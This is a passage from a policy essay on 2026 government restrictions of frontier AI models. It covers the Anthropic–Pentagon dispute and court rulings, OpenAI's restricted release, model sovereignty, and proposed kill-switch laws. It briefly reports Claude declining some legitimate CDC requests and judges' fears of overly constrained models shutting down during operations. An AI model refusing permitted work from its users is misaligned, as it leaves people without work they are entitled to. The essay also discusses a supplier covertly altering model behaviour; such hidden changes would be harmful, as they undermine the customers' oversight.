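The government took a gentler approach with OpenAI. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to about 20 approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but it had not expected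 restrictions this severe.

OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and that it did not reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company still accepted the limits as a short-term step. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House later cleared a general release, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July.

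OpenAI's customers therefore waited 13 days, but they lost nothing they were already using. OpenAI had also been showing the model to officials for about a month, so there was time to disagree before the launch. This is a much better example of government control than the Anthropic order, though it's not clear that the government could have managed it without that order. Trump's executive order of 2 June only set up a voluntary process for sharing models before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The request to OpenAI was technically voluntary, but the government had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI was under pressure to comply.

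### Whose interests a home government serves

Governments have motives of their own that can distort their judgment. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and Anthropic was challenging its blacklisting in court. Senator Mark Warner asked whether security concerns had driven the June order "or something else", according to CyberScoop. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way (Kahn, 2026, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

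The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against the theory that this was revenge, because OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration. Officials did treat OpenAI more gently, making a request and discussing it for weeks, whereas they gave Anthropic 90 minutes and threatened prosecution. But OpenAI agreed to what they asked and Anthropic refused, which might explain the difference without favouritism. Anthropic had also made the government's argument easier by telling the world that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. One security researcher remarked that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, people will eventually believe it.

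The administration's policy on computer chips is harder to explain. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, pointed out that the bureau that stopped Fable and Mythos also had a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China, in return for a share of the proceeds (CyberScoop, *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*). A defender could say that a chip takes time to become a threat, whereas a hacking tool is useful immediately. Even so, a government that worries about Chinese military intelligence and also earns money from Chinese chip purchases has a conflict of interest much like the one it sees in Anthropic.

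Members of Congress found the decision difficult to examine. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when Fable could return. At the July hearing Kessler said that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter restricting Fable and didn't need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, so a company's request to sell one item abroad can face more scrutiny inside the government than an order that removes a model worldwide.

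American voters can punish a government that uses this power badly, but most of the people whom the June order was meant to exclude cannot vote in American elections. Britain's prime minister asked on their behalf and was refused.

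## The view that the customer should never depend on an outside switch

When Washington refused to exempt Britain from the June shutdown, Britain had no way to keep using the models. Some customers never want to be in that position, so they think anything important should run on a model that nobody else can withdraw or restrict. Governments outside the United States worry about American companies and the officials who can give those companies orders. The US military worries about its own suppliers, and acted on that worry more than three months before the shutdown.

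The Pentagon has many more options than a health ministry in Portugal. It can choose among several American suppliers, run a model on its own networks and threaten a company that won't cooperate.

### Anthropic's two limits

This history of the dispute comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser rules than the public one. The Pentagon could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks a target without a human decision.

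These two limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have minded them at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for its staff to read, and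 a model could assemble them into a profile of every person in a city.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". This meant that a supplier could no longer rule out a legal use that it considered dangerous or wrong.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from its technology contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because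 the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

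### The "operational veto" argument

The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael argued that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The Pentagon, he argued, would then be relying on a black box controlled by "a hostile party".

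Suppose a command centre uses Claude to sort intelligence reports during an air campaign. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, which would rule out the most dramatic danger, that Anthropic objects to the campaign and switches the model off. The government did not rebut this evidence and later backed away from this part of its case.

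Michael's other worry was that Anthropic could build its objections into the model. The government told Lin that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change Claude's behaviour before delivering it. Such changes are harder to rule out, because even a model's developer can't predict everything it will do. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before approving it, and Lin noted that the government didn't explain in its evidence why those tests wouldn't catch the problem. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model therefore wouldn't remove the danger of hidden changes unless the competitor were more trustworthy.

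There is little evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. Michael wrote that it had demanded an "approval role". He later explained that he meant a meeting in December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to make that call during a missile attack, so Michael had reason to dislike the idea. But Anthropic was offering an exception to its own ban, and the court record shows no attempt to control operations beyond the contractual limits.

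He also complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The executive's concern is unclear. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

The argument is more convincing without the accusations of sabotage. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes this version in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), emphasising the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander needs to know in advance whether a tool will work. Even an honest supplier with a clear contract can leave room for doubt, because people disagree about what counts as surveillance or autonomy.

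In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. A delay like that is tolerable in an office but could get people killed in combat, which is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on different terms or buy from someone else. Hegseth went further than either, and the lawsuits were largely about whether he was allowed to do so.

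### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which define the term similarly but not identically. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
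| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

The words in the right-hand column are broader. An American company with a Top Secret clearance is certainly a "person" in the legal sense, but calling it an adversary is a stretch. "Manipulate" can also describe things a supplier does openly and without hostility, whereas "subvert" suggests bad intent.

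Lin had temporarily blocked the measures in March. In her final ruling she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had penalised the company without giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in § 3252. She thought the government's own behaviour showed it didn't really fear sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within weeks officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

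Lin's ruling covered Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors as well as the formal designation. It didn't require the Pentagon to buy anything, and she accepted that the military was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's access to AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

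Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas ruled for the Pentagon in September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", so he didn't need to find that the company could switch off a model remotely. The dispute about the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

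Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A customer that ran its own copy of the model on its own computers, disconnected from the internet, could therefore still have this problem. The customer would need a say in how the model is trained to avoid it.

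Katsas and Lin disagreed outright about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's reasoning at length. He pointed out that Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it. The Pentagon gave it a large contract anyway, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term. When the government made much the same argument, Lin noted that the two limits had also been in place for years, and that nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

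The timing can't settle this, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same statement. Katsas explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but less well why Hegseth banned contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, since that ban did nothing to make military software more reliable. But Lin was reviewing that ban, while Katsas was reviewing a narrower decision about the Pentagon's own supply chain.

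They also differed on whether Anthropic had a fair hearing. The 2018 law behind § 4713 normally requires the government to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but allows a delay when national security is urgent. Katsas was satisfied that Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair opportunity to object afterwards. According to Anthropic (2026), it received the Pentagon's letter on 4 March but did not receive the formal determination until 19 March. The Pentagon also gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from their systems, which makes the urgency harder to understand.

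The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She concluded that the law didn't authorise the Pentagon's action, so she didn't need to decide the free speech question. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points of its reading of the law, when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind differently.

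Under the majority's reasoning, a determined official could probably find a similar "risk" in any major provider, because they all train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, so it isn't neutral, but the worry seems justified.

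On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government would probably appeal Lin's ruling too.

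Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. A contractor that builds both fighter jets and airliners should still be able to use Claude for the airliners.

Even the Pentagon couldn't drop Anthropic immediately. Trump gave it six months and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the transition, though Amodei had already offered to help with a handover. A foreign government that loses access to an American model can't count on having six months to switch, and it has no comparable way to make an American company keep supplying it.

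### Governments outside the United States

In the June shutdown, Anthropic had to stop serving European customers it wanted to keep, which confirmed what many foreign officials already suspected. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a letter published that month by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the shutdown and Anthropic's own limits on Fable were speeding up countries' efforts to get AI "that no one else can terminate". In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, says he thinks locking down powerful models mainly demonstrates who is in control. Both writers favour open technology, and neither claim shows how much money or effort governments have added since June.

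European governments had started on this problem earlier, mostly by trying to depend less on American cloud companies. France's cybersecurity agency certifies cloud services under a scheme called SecNumCloud, which limits non-European ownership and requires protection against foreign laws. French government bodies are supposed to use such services for especially sensitive data. In April 2025 the European Commission announced plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

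These measures deal with who owns the computers, which is only part of the problem. A French hospital could keep its patient records in a certified French data centre and send questions about them to Claude. If the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, the hospital would still have its records but would lose access to Claude. A European cloud protects against this only if it also holds a copy of the model and can legally keep running it.

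Some countries have therefore paid for models of their own. In September 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model that no foreign company can withdraw. But even its larger version, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is small compared with the leading commercial models. Apertus might draft a letter or summarise a regulation well, but it's unlikely to replace Mythos for an agency that needs to find hidden flaws in a power grid's software.

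Downloading a model that somebody else has trained is much cheaper. Several of the best-known open-weight models are Chinese, including those from DeepSeek and Qwen. A ministry in Jakarta that installs one on its own computers doesn't need anyone in Beijing or Washington to keep it running. It does have to trust the training, much as the Pentagon had to trust Anthropic's. It also has no guarantee that the developer will publish the next version. This matters because, according to Lin's account of Claude, a model can't be updated like ordinary software, so the developer has to train a new one to replace it. A downloaded copy keeps working but falls further behind newer models.

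A government that wants the best hosted models can try to negotiate better contracts. It could ask for several months' notice before a suspension, help moving to another supplier, and an independent decision when the provider accuses it of breaking the rules. The Pentagon's 180 days give some idea of how long a large organisation needs to switch, while Anthropic's standard notice is only 30 days.

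Contracts can protect customers from a provider that changes its mind, but they offer much less protection from the provider's government. Even if Anthropic had promised Germany a year's notice, Lutnick's letter would still have forbidden the company to serve Germans that evening. The most a provider can realistically offer is to contest such an order in court, as Microsoft has promised its European customers.

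### What independence costs

A customer can misuse a model unchecked if nobody else can cut off its access. Anthropic has less control over Claude Gov than over the commercial version of Claude, which has safeguards that can interrupt a user. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. If the Pentagon had used it for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of this from a journalist or a whistleblower.

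Supporters of independence can answer that courts, legislatures and voters should restrain a government, and that a software company is a poor substitute. That is fair where those institutions work, but "any lawful use" is a weak limit where a government can rewrite the law to suit itself. A police force that tracks dissidents with a downloaded model may be acting lawfully, and the developer can't cut off its access. Amodei objected that even in the United States, the law had not caught up with what AI can do.

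The loss of control also matters when nobody means any harm. If researchers discover that a hosted model gives dangerous medical advice, the provider can fix or withdraw it for every customer at once. With a downloaded model, each hospital that uses it has to hear about the problem and deal with it, and some won't.

Money is another obstacle. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for developing models. That is a huge sum for a public technology programme, but less than Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. India, with more than a billion people, approved about $1.25 billion for its national AI programme in 2024. Most countries could spend far less than this, and they would need to keep spending, because models soon stop being competitive. They would probably also buy their chips from Nvidia, an American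 company, which would give the US government another way to apply pressure.

Full independence is therefore out of reach for nearly everyone, but a customer can prepare for an interruption. A tax office could use the best hosted model on ordinary days and keep an open-weight one installed and tested in case it loses access. The companies that signed backup contracts after the June shutdown did something similar. This costs far less than training a national model and works well for tasks that a somewhat weaker model can handle. A government that needs the most advanced model, for example to find software flaws before an attacker does, still depends on the company that makes it.

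## The view that only a legal process with independent review should decide

A backup model helps a customer get through a shutdown, but it doesn't prevent an unjustified one. Some people therefore want to stop a chief executive, a commerce secretary or any other individual from making the decision alone. Under their approach, a legislature writes the rules in advance, an official has to show that a particular case meets them, and a court or another independent body checks the official's claim.

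In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei compared advanced AI models to aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model if the tests showed an unacceptable risk, but only for those four dangers and with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

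Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's accompanying legislative proposal, adds fines that are tied to worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover only companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The thresholds partly address this criticism by exempting small rivals, but a rival that grew past them would probably find the costs harder to bear than Anthropic would.

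In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argued that Congress needed to act even if the two sides settled their dispute. He thought the government had a plausible legal basis, but he objected to a "standardless export letter" based on contested facts. He wanted "meaningful standards and a defined process" for any future order.

### What a legitimate order needs

Anthropic's call for a fair and technically grounded process is hard to disagree with, and too vague to test an order against. Combined with Rozenshtein's argument and the bills now before Congress, it suggests six more specific requirements:

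- Legal basis: a law already gives this official the power to restrict a model for this kind of reason.
- Reasons: the official puts the evidence and the danger in writing, in enough detail for the company to answer.
- Narrowness: the order covers only the users, places or abilities that create the danger.
- Notice: the company gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless waiting would be too dangerous.
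- Appeal: someone who doesn't answer to the official can overturn the order.
- Expiry: the order ends on a fixed date unless the official justifies it again.

Giving good reasons for a restriction requires an agreed test of danger, which the United States doesn't have. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already evaluates models. But Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that no published standard connects CAISI's findings to particular restrictions. Hoefer describes two possible tests, one for whether a model adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools and one only for whether it has a dangerous ability.

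Fable would probably have passed the first test, at least for the jailbreak Amazon found, since weaker models could do the same things. It could easily have failed the second. Hoefer takes the second test seriously because a government can't take back an ability once it has spread. He also suspects that officials will gradually come to favour it because they only need to examine one model, whereas the first test requires them to know what every other model can do.

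### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had created a review process ten days before the shutdown, but it was voluntary. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", was the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating advanced models before their release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

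President Trump's executive order on AI directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, administered by the National Security Agency. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also rules out using this process to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement", according to Miami Herald's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*.

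The June order meets few of the six requirements. It gave officials no power to block a model, so it needed no appeal or expiry date. Officials had to use export law to get Fable withdrawn. After both models returned, Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told businesses that government approval still lacked a set process and that models could disappear "at a moment's notice".

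### The bills in Congress

Members of both parties now want the government to be able to block dangerous models. A July bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block models in a draft bill that would also override state AI laws. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

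In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three main proposals as of 4 December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Usually, a company can release a model unless the government blocks it. Refusing approval doesn't take away anything customers already use. But testers will sometimes miss a danger, so a government with a licensing system would still need a way to withdraw a model later.

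The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. They had published an outline on 19 November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, including the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary would also gain the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. For more than a year, the Secretary might be able to halt a model without the standards and evaluators meant to show whether that is justified.

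MONITOR and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an OpenAI plan, notes that there are only about five leading AI companies. Government testing might therefore be faster and more independent than creating a new private industry of assessors, though an understaffed agency couldn't keep up with every release. If the assessors are late or unreliable, an appeal court will be reviewing a bad finding.

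### How a FRONTIER emergency order would work

Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and four colleagues from both parties, seven weeks after a discussion draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. She has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version, which sets no binding federal safety standards. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the July version's unusually detailed emergency procedure.

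Suppose a verification organisation discovers that a model can help people make a biological weapon. If it decides the risk is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, lasting 45 days, on a preliminary view of the evidence. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. To extend the restriction, the Secretary needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which supports a final order for another 90 days. Any renewal needs a fresh finding.

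Each order must include the reasons for it and what the company must do to get it lifted. The company can ask for a quick administrative hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress gets a copy of every order. A company that disobeys could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

The European Union already has a comparable power under its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which, like Claude, can do many kinds of task. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

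| | FRONTIER Act, July version | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | US Commerce Secretary | European Commission |
| Test | Imminent catastrophic risk | Action is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Notice | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless too urgent | At least 10 working days to respond, unless too urgent |
| Duration | 45 days, then 90, renewable on a fresh finding | No fixed end, but the measure must go once the provider has fixed the problem |
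| Appeal | Administrative hearing, then federal courts | EU courts |

The European test is much looser, and there is no automatic expiry. The Commission also investigates the provider, decides the case and imposes the fine, so independent review starts only when the provider goes to court. But the Commission can choose a milder measure than a recall, or make a provider's own promises binding. Its power extends only to the European market, so it can remove a model from that market but couldn't have kept Fable running for Europeans in June.

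### Would the July bill have saved Fable?

Under the July version of FRONTIER, Lutnick would have had to show more than an "unacceptable risk" that foreign spies might obtain the models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so in one of a few listed ways, such as giving help with a cyberweapon that "is not publicly available". The few software flaws in Amazon's report seem well short of that threshold.

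Two details of the bill's text would have helped Lutnick, though. The bill excludes information only if people can already get it from a source "other than a foundation model" (a broadly capable AI system), so the exclusion wouldn't have covered Anthropic's comparison of Fable with other AI models. Anthropic could still have argued that help anyone can get from GPT-5.5 is publicly available. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away.

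The time limits wouldn't have helped Anthropic either, because the government lifted its controls after 18 days and a provisional order could have lasted 45. The company would have gained more from the written reasons and the conditions for lifting the order.

The July version makes this procedure the only way federal officials can restrict an advanced model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the Commerce Department could perhaps still use export law to restrict a model without a hearing if it gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army. Congress would have to explicitly close this gap to prevent that.

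### Anthropic's court-first bill

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson said in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) that the bill would require developers to test the most powerful models, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security. The dispute was mostly about what the government could do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

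Under the draft described in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department couldn't issue an order itself. It would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case of its own, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

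Anthropic had reason to want a sceptical judge, because three weeks earlier it had lost its case against the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the same court would hear appeals against emergency orders, so a right of appeal might protect a company less than it appears to.

Still, Calvin's objection seems right. A judge who hears only about the downsides of blocking a model will tend to leave it running. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, so Hashim argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

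In June, Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block models, but by October it had proposed a version that would be very hard to use. Its experience with Hegseth and Lutnick explains the change, but a law also has to work when the officials are honest and the model is dangerous.

### Emergencies, secrets and abuse

A hearing could take too long if a model is already helping someone attack hospitals. FRONTIER lets the Secretary act first and justify the order later. Having to justify the order limits the damage from a mistake, but 45 days is a long time to lose a service, and the two stages add up to 135 days. Anthropic had a newer version of Mythos within about three months, so an order that ran the full 135 days could outlast the model's useful life. American courts can issue temporary orders in a day or so when they must, and a law could require a judge to review a provisional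 order within the first week.

Slow review can also outlast the order being reviewed. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation and didn't rule on it until late September. A 90-day order would expire during an appeal that long, and American courts usually decline to decide disputes that have already ended. They make an exception for short-lived measures that are likely to be repeated, but a company couldn't count on that exception.

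Some evidence will be secret, for instance if an intelligence agency learned from a source abroad that a hostile group had access to a model. Judges can read such evidence in private, but a company can't rebut evidence it isn't allowed to see. Britain and Canada sometimes use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who argue for the excluded person in closed hearings. AI companies may have a simpler solution. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, so some of its own engineers could presumably read the evidence and explain to the judge what the model can do. Secret standards are a harder problem than secret evidence. The NSA's tests under the June order are classified, and if Congress attached penalties to them, a company might not know where the limit was until it had crossed it.

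The most serious worry is that a standing power to block models will attract officials who want to use it against critics. Expiry dates offer limited protection. Under the National Emergencies Act, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The FRONTIER procedure is stricter, because the Secretary must make a new finding and defend it if the company asks for a hearing.

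These safeguards don't help if the company complies before there is an order. An official could call a chief executive, mention the power to issue one, and ask the company to take a model down by that evening. There would be no written finding to challenge and nothing to send to Congress. The requests to Anthropic and OpenAI in June both began informally, so a good law should probably require officials to record and report such requests too.

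### Wars and other countries

All these proposals deal mainly with dangerous models rather than dangerous customers. An armed group that uses an ordinary chatbot to plan roadblocks and write threats would rarely meet FRONTIER's test of catastrophic risk, so the provider would still decide alone whether to close the group's account or withdraw from the whole country. Legislators could at least require the provider to explain its decision. EU law already requires social networks to do this when they suspend a user, and lets the user take the dispute to an independent body.

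Finding someone to review a decision is harder when it concerns a country at war. A court in San Francisco knows little about Yemen, and the US government may be arming one of the sides. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council tell member states to interrupt trade and communications with a country, which could presumably include access to AI. But any of the five permanent members can veto this, including the United States and China, which produce most of the leading models. The Council would therefore be least likely to act in the wars that matter most to those two countries.

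In 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international authority, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectors, that could inspect advanced AI systems and limit their deployment. The proposal was meant for future superintelligence, and nobody seems to have worked out a similar scheme for deciding who may use today's models in a particular war. A smaller group of allies could agree more easily on a common list of banned users, though people in the affected country might think the list favours one side.

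A joint decision by many governments can also be unfair to the person it affects. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled a European asset freeze against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN Security Council's terrorism list, because he had received neither the evidence against him nor a fair hearing. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. If an international body ever decides who may use AI in a war zone, it will need a similar reviewer from the start, because a clinic mistaken for a militia can't wait years to regain access.

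## Can a restriction hit only the people and uses it is meant for?

The provider of a hosted model has to infer who is using it from an internet address, the text of the requests, and sometimes a phone number and a bank card. It could easily mistake a clinic for a militia. This is a problem whoever decides on the restriction, because even a precisely worded order is hard to obey if the provider can't tell whom it covers.

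### Where a user seems to be

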